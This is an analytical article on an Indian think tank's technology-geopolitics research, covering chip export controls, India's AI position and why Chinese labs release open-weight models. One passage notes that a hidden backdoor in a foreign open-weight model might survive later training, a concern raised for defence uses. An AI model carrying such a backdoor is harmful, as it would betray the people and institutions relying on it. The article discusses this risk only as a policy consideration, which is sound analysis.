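# The Takshashila Institution's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme

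## The programme, its people and its view of India's interests

The High-Tech Geopolitics Programme is a research group at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, India. Its researchers study how states use technology to gain power over one another, and they openly take the standpoint of India's interests. Their subjects include semiconductors, critical minerals, telecommunications, quantum computing and artificial intelligence.

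The institution dates from 2010. Its director, Nitin Pai, studied electrical engineering and worked on technology policy for the Singapore government before he returned to India in 2012, according to Business Standard's *Nitin Pai*. Pai told Ravichander, who interviewed him for the research network On Think Tanks, that the institution's purpose was to "build the intellectual foundations of an India with global interests". On Think Tanks has named two different people as his co-founder. Its *Takshashila Institution*, a directory entry last updated in June 2025, names Narayan Ramachandran. It had earlier named V. Anantha Nageswaran, an economist who is now Chief Economic Adviser to the Government of India. The 2025 entry gives a staff of 45, up from 19 in 2019, and classes Takshashila as a "boundary" organisation, one with only some features of a think tank. This is probably because Takshashila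 also teaches, and it counts roughly 10,000 alumni.

### Money and independence

Pai explained in a July 2015 post, forwarded to a mailing list by Dave (2015, *Five years of Takshashila*), that the founders had decided to take only Indian money. He wrote that a body that wanted to think for India would look odd relying on foreign donations, and that foreign grants would give opponents an easy way to dismiss its arguments. His example was a paper in favour of allowing full foreign ownership in defence production, which would have looked bought if the institution had accepted even an unconditional grant from a respectable foreign foundation.

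The biggest donor at the time was the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani. Pai wrote that she had never hinted at what positions the institution should take. *Takshashila featured in a piece on credible thinktanks* reproduces a passage from The Economic Times that described a "clear pro-market agenda" and reported that Nilekani funded the institution despite disagreeing with Pai on many development questions. Anyone can complain about partisanship to the institution's ombudsman, a trustee with no part in management.

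Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Takshashila Institution or its donor, and much of it is more than a decade old. In the more recent *Pay It Forward*, an appeal to its alumni, the institution argues that its independence rests on a wide base of small supporters. It says that tuition does not cover its costs and that it does not tailor research to donors. A sceptic would want a current list of donors and amounts. The institution does not claim to be neutral. Pai was content with the label "liberal nationalism", and the code of conduct in *Welcome to Takshashila* commits everyone associated with the institution to "put India's national interest first".

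### The people

Pranay Kotasthane, the institution's deputy director, chairs the programme. He previously worked on integrated circuit design for mobile processors at two large companies, according to his Takshashila Institution profile, *Pranay Kotasthane*. He co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, a book on the geopolitics of semiconductors. He also co-writes a newsletter on public policy and co-hosts Puliyabaazi, a Hindi-Urdu podcast. Besides technology, his papers cover subjects including public finance, Pakistan and the metro line in Bengaluru.

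Bharath Reddy previously spent 12 years building software for 4G base stations. His Takshashila Institution profile, *Bharath Reddy*, lists his fields as AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications. He also manages the technology course. Rijesh Panicker works on quantum technologies and, with Reddy, on the spread of AI through the Indian economy. Arindam Goswami is a computer engineer who worked in financial technology and ran backend engineering at the streaming service SonyLIV, according to an older, undated version of the Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page. He writes many of the programme's short pieces on AI. Lokendra Sharma covers cyberspace and nuclear matters.

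In June 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page listed fourteen people, including Pai, Sridhar Krishna, Anwesha Sen, Adya Madhavan, and Saurabh Todi, who manages a fellowship. In November 2026, the institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed eight, including Shobhankita Reddy, who was not on the June list. The November page covers only the AI team, so someone missing from it has not necessarily left.

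### Technology as a matter of state

By June 2022 the programme was publishing under its own name. It responds to a change in world politics that Kotasthane (2023) described in February 2023 in *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World*. He argued that industry and academia shaped most technologies until about 2018, but that governments now see these technologies as sources of national power and intervene to steer them. His opening example was a meeting between the American and Indian national security advisers in January 2023. Such officials normally discuss defence cooperation and terrorism, but these two discussed hackathons, chip packaging and exchanges of science students.

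India had its own reasons for the change. In *India's technology competition with China*, a November 2023 podcast, Kotasthane told Madan that Indian policy towards Chinese technology had long been "economic first", meaning that trade should continue if it benefited people. Officials began to ask what it would mean to depend on an adversary for critical infrastructure after the military stand-off with China at Doklam in 2017, and far more sharply after the deadly border clash at Galwan in 2020. Within days of Galwan the government banned 59 Chinese apps, though Kotasthane noted that it published no evidence against them.

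In the 2023 paper, Kotasthane set out four expectations for the following decade. First, he expected trade wars to be mainly technology wars. Nuclear weapons make a large conventional war unlikely, and globalisation makes a complete economic break too costly, but nobody understands the corresponding limits in high technology, and governments are willing to pay for separation there. Second, he thought rivalry might produce sudden breakthroughs. He borrowed the idea of "creative insecurity" from the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, who argues that states invest in innovation when they fear outside threats more than quarrels at home. Third, he expected private firms to move closer to their governments, as Intel did when it dropped plans for a factory in China and invested in costlier ones in the United States. Fourth, he expected rival powers to share technology selectively, with partners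 whose strengths complement their own.

The expectation of selective cooperation has held up best. India joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on chip and AI supply chains, in February 2026, after the programme's researchers had written about a "Pax Silica Minus India". By December the Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) treated technology as increasingly central to India's ties with the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea. The technology war has also arrived, and China now wages it too. By mid-October 2026 Reddy was analysing a Chinese order restricting AI exports. But the American tariffs of 2025 applied to almost every kind of good, which fits poorly with the idea that technology is at the core of every trade war.

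The record on firms is mixed. Intel's about-turn was a good example in 2023, but by June 2026 the programme had itself published two pieces on a clash between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Kotasthane wrote only that rivalry "might" produce breakthroughs, so it is hard to see what evidence would have counted against him. Even confirming the claim would require showing that insecurity caused the breakthroughs.

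The paper also has a table that matches policy instruments to the objectives they might serve. The choice of instrument depends on the technology. Kotasthane thought that limits on the movement of skilled workers matter more in AI research, while for advanced chips governments would turn to investment restrictions and export controls, the laws that forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. He judged that one older instrument, keeping an adversary dependent on one's own products to manage its progress, was no longer part of respectable debate. But the idea returned in 2025, when the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a less powerful AI chip, and American officials defended the decision as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

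### National interest and atmashakti

The programme's fullest statement of what India should want is *A Techno-Strategic Doctrine for India*, which the Takshashila Institution dates to 13 June 2022. It is a think tank's proposal, though it is worded like a government document ("India will...", "India shall..."). It consists of a preamble, five objectives and ten approaches.

The preamble describes technology as "a means to bring peace and prosperity to all Indian citizens", and the programme concludes from this that unhindered access to advanced knowledge is in India's interest. The first objective, however, is to make India a major power. Much of the rest is meant to serve both aims. The programme says India should maintain the largest pool of talent in every technological sector, argue for the free movement of people, knowledge and capital, and become a "vital node" in the world's technology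 system. It also says India should champion open technologies to protect its autonomy, and have top-tier capabilities for information warfare and laws that protect citizens' data and "cognitive autonomy".

The doctrine does not rank these aims, although they conflict. A cheap Chinese component, for example, may serve prosperity but harm security. In the conversation with Madan, Kotasthane proposed defining critical technology narrowly and trading freely in everything else. He said that India prefers American technology to Chinese but can still learn from Chinese companies, even in chips, much as China learned from American ones. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, the other guest, objected that Beijing has shown it can use all sorts of flows as weapons, so India must first ask what would happen if China cut each one off. Ray's test is more demanding and puts the burden of proof on whoever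 wants to buy. It does not refute Kotasthane's position, however, since a product that India could replace within weeks would pass.

*Atmashakti* is the programme's word for strength in a few chosen segments of technology. The programme contrasts it with *atmanirbharta*, or self-reliance, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a national slogan in 2020. *Tech Atmashakti, Not Tech Atmanirbharta*, in the magazine India's World, begins by distinguishing four meanings of "technological sovereignty", which have different consequences for policy. In chips, for example, self-sufficiency would mean trying to own every stage of production. Kotasthane (2025), in *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector*, argued that no country can do this, and that India should seek a strong presence at several stages, enough to give it leverage over other countries.

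### Research outside AI

That argument is central to the programme's semiconductor research, called the Siliconpolitik project. India starts from a weak position. Ray told Madan that $4.25 billion of India's roughly $5.38 billion in chip imports in 2021 came from China. In his papers, Kotasthane therefore argues for partnerships with Taiwan, with the European Union and within the Quad, the grouping of India, the United States, Japan and Australia.

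The programme wants India to become a global supplier of rare earths, which are metals with commercial and military uses. Its researchers have argued for more recycling, for expanding output at existing mines, and for letting private companies mine monazite, a mineral that contains rare earths.

Open technology covers software, hardware, data, standards and networks that no single owner controls. The programme advises India to build on open technology because it reduces dependence on any one foreign supplier. Kotasthane's examples include RISC-V, an open alternative to the chip instruction sets of the British company Arm, and Open RAN, which lets an operator buy the parts of a mobile network from different makers.

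The quantum computing research has a broader scope. Panicker and others assess India's strengths and weaknesses and propose policies to build a domestic ecosystem.

### A survey of 502 people

In November and December 2024 the programme asked the public how India should handle these issues. Shet and Sharma (2025), in *Technopolitik*, reported 502 anonymous responses to ten questions. They did not draw a sample and called the method non-scientific. About 40% of respondents worked in the private sector and 21.5% in defence and the security forces, so the results describe the views of an interested public rather than, as the report claims, what "Indian people think".

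On the main question, 43.8% wanted India to collaborate with the United States, Britain and France, and 36.1% wanted indigenous technology "even if it is not the best in class". That qualification may have put some respondents off the indigenous option. Collaboration was the most popular answer but did not have the majority that Shet and Sharma reported. Asked to name India's key partner in critical technologies, 45.4% chose the United States, 20.5% Israel, 18.1% France, 12.9% Russia and 3% China. Among defence and security respondents, Israel came first with 35.2%, against 31.5% for the United States.

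Among respondents, 49.8% wanted the government to prioritise chip factories and 44.8% wanted it to prioritise chip design companies. On AI regulation, 35.7% preferred Japan's emphasis on education and human-centred AI, 30.3% preferred the European Union's risk-based rules and 29.7% preferred the light American approach.

One headline finding depends on how the rankings are counted. Shet and Sharma stressed that more respondents put talent first among the sources of national power (21.7%) than technology (14.9%). But their stated method was to add up all the ranks for each source and place the lowest total first. On the published figures, economic power comes first with 1,174, technology second with 1,418 and military power third with 1,532. Talent comes fourth with 1,580 because half the respondents put it in one of the last two places.

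### Outlets and influence

The programme's regular newsletter, Technopolitik, had reached issue 157 by May 2026 and has separate strands on chips, space and Chinese technology. Its researchers also write for Indian newspapers, chiefly The Hindu and The Indian Express. They teach a 12-week certificate in technology and policy and a six-week course on the politics of AI. A fellowship, the Network for Advanced Study of Technology Geopolitics, brings in people from outside, and the Takshashila Institution has held a three-day academic conference for it.

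Policy advisories are the institution's most direct channel to the state. In them, it comments on drafts that the authorities have released for consultation, such as the 2026 draft regulations on the use of AI in courts. The advisories show what the institution asked for, but they do not show that an official changed a rule because of it.

The closest tie to government is through Nageswaran, the Chief Economic Adviser, who is a former trustee. In *Building Strategic Leverage in the Emerging New World Order* (2026), a talk in Princeton's online series Markus' Academy, he presented a growth strategy with three pillars: intelligent import substitution, strategic resilience and strategic indispensability. The third is close to what Kotasthane means by leverage. This similarity does not prove that the government took anything from Takshashila, because the idea was already in wide circulation.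 Nachiappan (2026), in *India's National Security Strategy*, also finds that critical technologies are becoming central to Indian security policy generally.

### Terms in the AI research

In its work on AI, the programme uses a scheme from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who divides AI into five layers. From the bottom up, they are: energy, chips, infrastructure (chiefly data centres), models and applications. Each layer needs the ones below it. The programme uses the scheme to ask, for each layer, who controls the supply and whether India could find a place there. Kotasthane summarises India's position as that of a "consumer-integrator", which takes chips and models from abroad and builds services with them.

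Compute is the processing capacity, mostly advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If a developer publishes these numbers, the model is called open-weight, and others can download, run and modify it on their own machines. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source.

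The researchers also use causal loop diagrams, in which arrows join things that can rise or fall. A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things being equal, the second thing moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. If a loop has an even number of minus signs, or none, it reinforces itself. For example, more users bring in more revenue, which pays for better models, which attract more users. If the number is odd, the loop counteracts the initial change. For example, new data centres raise the demand for electricity, which raises the price and discourages further building. The signs show only direction, so when a diagram contains both kinds of loop, one needs quantities to know which will prevail.

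## Chip export controls on China, seen from India

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Americans disagree about whether this helps their country. India has no say in the policy, although it buys its chips from the same companies. The programme published two papers on the subject in early 2026. In February, Arindam Goswami examined when earlier attempts to keep technology from other states had worked. In April, Pranay Kotasthane asked what India should want in the case of Nvidia and China.

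### When denial works

A technology denial regime is a set of rules that one or more states use to keep a technology from another state. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* sorts these regimes by how much of the supply chain the imposing states control and how closely they cooperate.

| | Close cooperation | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong control of supply | Iron Gate (nuclear technology) | Fragile Bloc (supercomputers) |
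| Weak control of supply | Paper Wall (biotechnology) | Hollow Threat (encryption) |

After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor, the main supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Few countries made the equipment, so the group could close off nearly every source. American companies also dominated supercomputers in the 1990s, but the United States restricted sales to India largely on its own, and India built its own machines and found other partners. In biotechnology, many governments coordinate their rules through the Australia Group, but production is too dispersed for the rules to stop much. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s lacked both international coordination and concentrated supply, since any competent programmer can implement the mathematics.

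A second grid sorts the targets by their own research capacity and their access to other partners. India's space programme had both, and it now sells cheap satellite launches. India's nuclear programme had research capacity but few partners, so it took decades. Pakistan relied on China and North Korea for nuclear and missile technology and developed little of its own. North Korea had neither research capacity nor partners when it sought advanced chipmaking.

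Goswami therefore thinks denial works when several states jointly control a tight supply chain and the target can neither build the technology nor get it elsewhere. His example of completely successful denial is Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, though he credits intelligence operations and military force as well as export controls. He advises governments to restrict a few critical items rather than whole fields, and to limit the restrictions to five to seven years if the target has strong research of its own. In a flowchart, he also advises them to wait until their coalition controls 70% of world production, but he offers that number only as an illustration.

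### Machine tools and other cases

Goswami opens a companion post for the Takshashila Institution with a case from 1982, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of Norway sold the Soviet Union nine precision milling machines for about $17 million. The export papers described them as simple equipment. The Soviets used the machines to cut quieter submarine propellers, which reduced the range at which the US Navy could detect their submarines from about a hundred miles to five. The US Department of Defense estimated that compensating would cost $30 billion, more than 1,700 times the value of the sale.

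Goswami uses the story to introduce how denial backfires, but it is better evidence that denial can be very valuable. Soviet submarines stayed loud while the ban held. The ban failed because companies in member countries of CoCom, the West's Cold War export control group, broke the rules. CoCom was an agreement without legal force, and France faced few consequences for selling the Soviets ten similar machines.

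His main example of a true backfire is the American embargo on China in 1950. He argues that it pushed China towards the Soviet Union, which supplied 156 industrial projects that gave China the base for its 1964 nuclear weapon. But the two countries had signed their alliance in February 1950, before the Korean War and the embargo. The embargo may still have deepened China's reliance on Soviet help.

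Goswami picked his cases to illustrate the grid. They can show how a regime fails and what to look for in a new one, but not how often denial fails, because he did not count all the attempts. They also cannot show how quickly India or China would have advanced if everyone had been willing to sell. Goswami says to judge a regime by the aims of the states that impose it, yet he treats the Indian nuclear case as a defeat because India eventually mastered the whole fuel cycle and signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2008. If the aim was delay, 34 years of extra cost looks closer to a success.

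He is also unsure how to classify the chip controls on China. In one passage he calls them a Fragile Bloc because the allies do not cooperate smoothly, but in another he says they at first resemble an Iron Gate, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined in and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. He forecasts three to five years of severe limits on Chinese chipmaking, then Chinese chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030, and parity in about a decade.

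Goswami expects attempts to restrict access to AI itself to work less well than chip controls, since algorithms and model weights are easy to transfer. Abhivardhan and Panda's *Chips, Code, and Control* similarly distinguishes semiconductors, which have chokepoints, from AI ecosystems, which remain more open and connected. The distinction is less clear than this suggests because AI models depend on chips.

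Finally, he forecasts that the world's technology market will split permanently into blocs. So far, some countries have avoided choosing between them. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese AI coalition, according to Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026). Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026) finds that countries of the Global South are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states offer more technology.

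### "Deny chips, deny AI"

Kotasthane examined the current case in the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the main type of AI chip. By April 2026, American policy on them had changed several times. In April 2025, Washington banned sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. Beijing then told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the chip. In January 2026, President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% surcharge for the US government.

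Kotasthane says the controls are meant to leave China short of compute, and therefore of AI capability, by denying it chips and the machines to make them. He accepts that the early steps have worked. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, while Taiwan's TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. But he argues that the last step has failed, because Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with plentiful energy, a large engineering workforce and better algorithms, such as "mixture-of-experts" designs that use only part of a model at a time. He would keep some limits on the best lithography machines but sees no strategic sense in restricting chips.

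Kotasthane's chief evidence is that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Kimi now compete near the frontier. He also cites Huawei's 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and its research spending of 192.3 billion yuan, but these figures are weak evidence about AI because Huawei also sells phones and network equipment. DeepSeek is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show what a developer can do without American chips. By his own account, it trained its V3 and R1 models on hardware equivalent to the H800, an Nvidia chip designed to stay within the 2022 limits. A US congressional committee also accused it of using restricted chips. At least part of the controls' failure, then, was that they did not keep capable American chips from Chinese developers.

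Smuggling raises the same difficulty. In 2024, American investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. No charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). If much of Chinese AI runs on chips that evaded the controls, a supporter of controls could reasonably argue for better enforcement rather than repeal.

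### India as a consumer-integrator

Jensen Huang argues from his five-layer scheme that Washington is sacrificing American chips to protect American models, and Kotasthane uses the same scheme to assess India's position. India is short of energy. Its consumption per head is among the lowest of the major economies, and its electricity regulations hold back new supply. Nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips without manufacturing them have a design centre in India, but foreign firms own most of the designs. The government has estimated the combined annual revenue of domestic chip design companies at less than ₹150 crore (1.5 billion rupees). Eight packaging and testing plants and one commercial chip factory are under construction.

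India's data centres have a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, an order of magnitude less than those of China or the United States. In March 2026, the Indian company Sarvam AI released a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch in India, with a focus on the country's ten most-spoken languages, but the model does not match the frontier models. India is strongest in AI applications, because its IT services companies have spent three decades fitting technology into other companies' businesses.

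This is what Kotasthane means by a consumer-integrator. Such an economy can earn a good deal, as Indian IT services have, but it depends on whoever supplies the layers underneath. He concludes that India should want several capable suppliers, including Chinese ones, because a supplier without competitors has little reason to offer reliable access on fair terms. For security reasons, India will not use Huawei's AI chips, but it can run Chinese open-weight models on other hardware. He makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where a hidden backdoor might survive later training.

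Joshi (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, which draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. The paper argues that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

### Two feedback loops

Kotasthane sets out the consequences of American policy in a causal loop diagram. When the United States exports more chips, more Chinese developers build on American technology. This brings American chip companies revenue, which pays for research and supports further exports. When exports fall, Chinese companies work harder on substitutes and produce more AI on their own hardware. Their success encourages more substitution and takes revenue from the American companies.

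India gets open models whether Chinese labs build on Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. Models built on Nvidia's chips suit the machines that India already has, and India can run those built on Huawei's chips on other hardware because the weights are separable from the chips. Kotasthane therefore thinks that India stands to lose a strong and commercially motivated chip supplier from the controls, rather than open models.

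This last step is doubtful. A company shut out of China has more reason to seek Indian customers, and when chips are scarce, every chip sold in China is one that India cannot buy. The diagram also has no variable for whether Chinese labs, or the Chinese government, are willing to keep releasing models, an omission that became more serious when China ordered restrictions on AI exports in October 2026.

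Another problem is that all the loops reinforce the initial change and none limits it. Kotasthane calls Chinese substitution "self-sustaining" once it has begun, but a Chinese company that wants to replace Nvidia still needs factories that can make enough good chips. His own account of SMIC describes this constraint, but the loops leave it out.

The substitution loop comes from *When the Chips Are Down*, Kotasthane's 2023 book with Abhiram Manchi. They argued that keeping an adversary dependent is an underrated strategy, and Kotasthane now says that the United States abandoned that strategy and set off a process it cannot easily reverse. Bharath Reddy described the change in an earlier essay for CASI, an India research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writing that American officials used to be content with a lead of a few generations but now want the largest lead possible.

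China's reaction to the H20 fits the claim that the process is hard to reverse, since Beijing discouraged purchases as soon as Washington allowed them. But it also weakens the case for selling now, because China may refuse American chips for fear of depending on them. The controls did not start the process, since China had already made domestic chips a national goal in its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025.

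Reddy and Kotasthane returned to the subject in *Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics*, which the Takshashila Institution published on 13 October 2026. A week later, Henry Farrell warned in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. Farrell is one of the two political scientists behind "weaponised interdependence", the theory Goswami draws on to predict that coercion drives other states to build alternative networks.

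### The 50,000-chip figure

Kotasthane's main example of unreliable American supply is the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May. He writes that it would have capped India's imports at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. The programme's own researchers had already explained why that number misleads. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, describe four routes by which Indian companies could have obtained chips:

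- A company with a "national validated end user" authorisation could deploy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027.
- One-time licences covered 50,000 H100-equivalents for the whole country until 2027, or 100,000 if India reached an agreement with the US government.
- A company could import 1,700 a year without a licence for small uses such as scientific research.
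- An older general authorisation, from 2007, might also have applied, but the framework left its role unclear.

The 50,000 cap applied only to the one-time licences. The limits were set in processing power, so a company that chose newer and stronger chips could deploy fewer of them. Even so, a single authorised company could have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest public one. India's national AI mission was aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs at the time. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* later put the country's clusters at 38,000 GPUs and proposed at least doubling them by 2028. After the repeal, the programme concluded in *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* that India could have got all the chips it wanted for the next few years.

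The main burden was the conditions on authorised companies, which had to meet strict American security standards and remove Chinese suppliers from their supply chains. Sahu and Rao thought approval would probably also require assurances between the two governments. Kotasthane had also objected that the framework used one instrument, export controls, for several goals.

His complaint about volatility holds without the 50,000 figure. Washington had not settled on a replacement by April 2026, and the politics became less predictable in November, when Huang, the most prominent advocate of sales to China, resigned over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for Beijing. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) linked his exit to possible tightening of policy while Congress debated a defence bill. Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*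 (2026) reports that Huang returned after 11 days and then faced questions in Congress, including on export controls.

### What Kotasthane wants India to do

Kotasthane makes four recommendations and puts the adoption of AI in Indian industry and public services first. The evidence since April supports that order. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, from October 2026, finds that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it and that much domestic capacity sits idle despite subsidised rates.

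This makes his second recommendation look less urgent, at least for chips. He wants India to use its membership of Pax Silica to negotiate guaranteed access to compute, since membership alone doesn't guarantee any particular quantity or price. But he also wants guaranteed access to models, where the risk has grown. In 2026 Anthropic's most powerful models suddenly became unavailable to non-Americans. Soumitra Dutta, whose work appears on his Bruegel page, argues that India's best defence against such a cut-off is a coalition that it should help lead. A writer for DefStrat prefers a harder bargain, in which India would supply robots and manufacturing capacity in exchange for chips and model access, and would stop if the United States cut it off.

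The third recommendation concerns CUDA, the software platform through which programmers use Nvidia's chips. CUDA is hard to leave because a decade of libraries, tools and trained engineers has built up around it. Kotasthane wants the government to fund open-source software that sits between the chips and the frameworks in which developers write their models, so that they can change chips without rewriting their work. Existing projects of this kind include Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. Funding such software would cost far less than building a chip factory, but it would mainly reduce India's dependence on Nvidia. With Huawei ruled out, the leading alternatives are also American and fall under the same export laws. India would become less dependent on Washington only if it had competitive chips of its own, which Kotasthane also wants the state to support.

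Fourth, he recommends using models from several sources: American ones where they are best, open Chinese ones where they are useful, and Indian ones where dependence on foreigners is unacceptable.

### The case for controls, and the evidence of late 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to keep the controls. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He regards chips as the main bottleneck for powerful AI, thinks China is several years behind in making advanced ones in quantity, and expects the decisive advances within those years. Both Amodei and Huang have a commercial interest, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and Huang's would profit from selling to them.

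Little in the programme's work contradicts Amodei on timing. Goswami forecasts three to five years of severe limits. Kotasthane accepts that the controls perhaps gained the United States two to three years in chipmaking, and he thinks it "quite likely" that some Chinese AI companies are short of compute. But he disagrees with Amodei about the stakes. He rejects the nuclear comparison and expects competitors to match any breakthrough soon. If he is right, a delay of a few years has little value.

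The shortage was still visible in November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate covers only two sites, but the reason for the gap bears directly on Kotasthane's argument. China has abundant energy, but cheap electricity can't make up for a lack of chips, and Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. Huawei's best chips also use energy less efficiently.

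Chinese chips are also replacing some American ones. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving users requires less advanced chips than training does, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for both. Still, the best Chinese models were only some months behind the American leaders, a much smaller gap than the one in hardware. Some of that closeness may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The final link in Kotasthane's chain looks weak but not broken, because a shortage of chips still hinders Chinese developers, though less than the hardware gap alone would suggest.

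Kotasthane's diagram shows a single outcome for India, its dependence on one AI provider. For India the balance also depends on a security risk that he mentions but leaves out of the diagram. China is a military rival that India has fought on the border, and compute that improves China's open models could also improve its cyber and military systems. Kotasthane replies that both powers already have offensive cyber capabilities and that India must strengthen its defences whoever trains the models. That is sound advice, but it does not show that India would be as safe if China had plenty of compute as it would be if China were short of it.

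## Why China releases its AI models, and a forecast tested

Kotasthane's case for selling chips to China assumed that Chinese labs would keep releasing their models. In August 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) examined that assumption. It offered five explanations for the releases and tried to predict when Beijing would start withholding models. Ten weeks later the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI, which makes it possible to test much of the paper's reasoning.

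The releases are puzzling because a lab that lets anyone download its weights gives up the easiest way to charge for them. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around 200 million, presumably dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recover such costs through subscriptions and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send queries to a model on the developer's servers. The Chinese labs released their weights instead and won users quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. Kotasthane and colleagues call this global usage, but it probably overstates China's share of all AI use because OpenRouter's customers are developers who choose among many models.

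### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the models cost little to train. The authors' main evidence is DeepSeek's disclosure in Nature that its R1 reasoning model cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure covers only the work that turned an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, into R1. DeepSeek's own technical report had put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Together the two come to roughly twenty times $294,000, still without salaries or failed experiments. R1 was still cheap, but the authors compare the $294,000 with the hundreds of millions that American labs reportedly spend, which sets the last stage of one project against the whole of another. Their own estimate for 2026 also fits badly with the idea that training costs next to nothing.

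Part of the saving may come from distillation, since a lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs can skip much of the original research. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. All three accusers have an interest in making the charge. The paper adds that K3 has identified itself as Claude, and that a study of tool use found Kimi K2 closer to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 than Claude models were to each other. Neither finding proves covert copying, because Claude's answers are common on the web and can end up in anyone's training data.

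Chinese labs also save money by building on each other's published models, which the technology writer Kevin Xu calls "shared artifacts". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies and are six to nine months behind them.

Prestige is the second explanation. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 wiped roughly $1 trillion off American technology stocks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping went to the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, announced a 29-country AI cooperation body called WAICO, and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. The authors found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think its reception abroad persuaded officials to postpone plans to restrict model weights. That is plausible, but they cite nothing that shows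 it.

Third, free models undercut American labs. An open model that is good enough for most commercial uses limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for theirs, which leaves them less to spend on the next generation. In March 2024, before Moonshot opened its own models, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a leader would be irrational to do so and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". After releasing Kimi K2, he described openness as partly a belief and partly a way to find customers who would build products on the model. This motive conflicts somewhat with distillation, since Chinese labs that ruined their American rivals would lose the models they learn from.

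The fourth explanation is that China can absorb the cost. Capital controls and state-dominated banks keep household savings in the country, which gives the state cheap money to invest. Provincial governments use vouchers to pay 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training. Cheap capital produced a "Hundred Model War", with 820 language models registered by early 2026, and the authors argue that the price war made open release the default. This last claim needs more support, because a price war explains why a company would offer its model for almost nothing, but the company could do that through an API without releasing the weights. The largest sum they cite, more than $150 billion in state-led investment since 2014, went to semiconductors.

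Finally, free models may create demand for other Chinese products. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said this is how his company benefits. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and developers who build on its free Qwen models can rent its servers to run them. The authors extend the argument to solar panels and other energy equipment. The link is weaker there, because a data centre abroad can run Qwen on Nvidia chips and electricity from any source, which is roughly what Kotasthane himself recommends for India.

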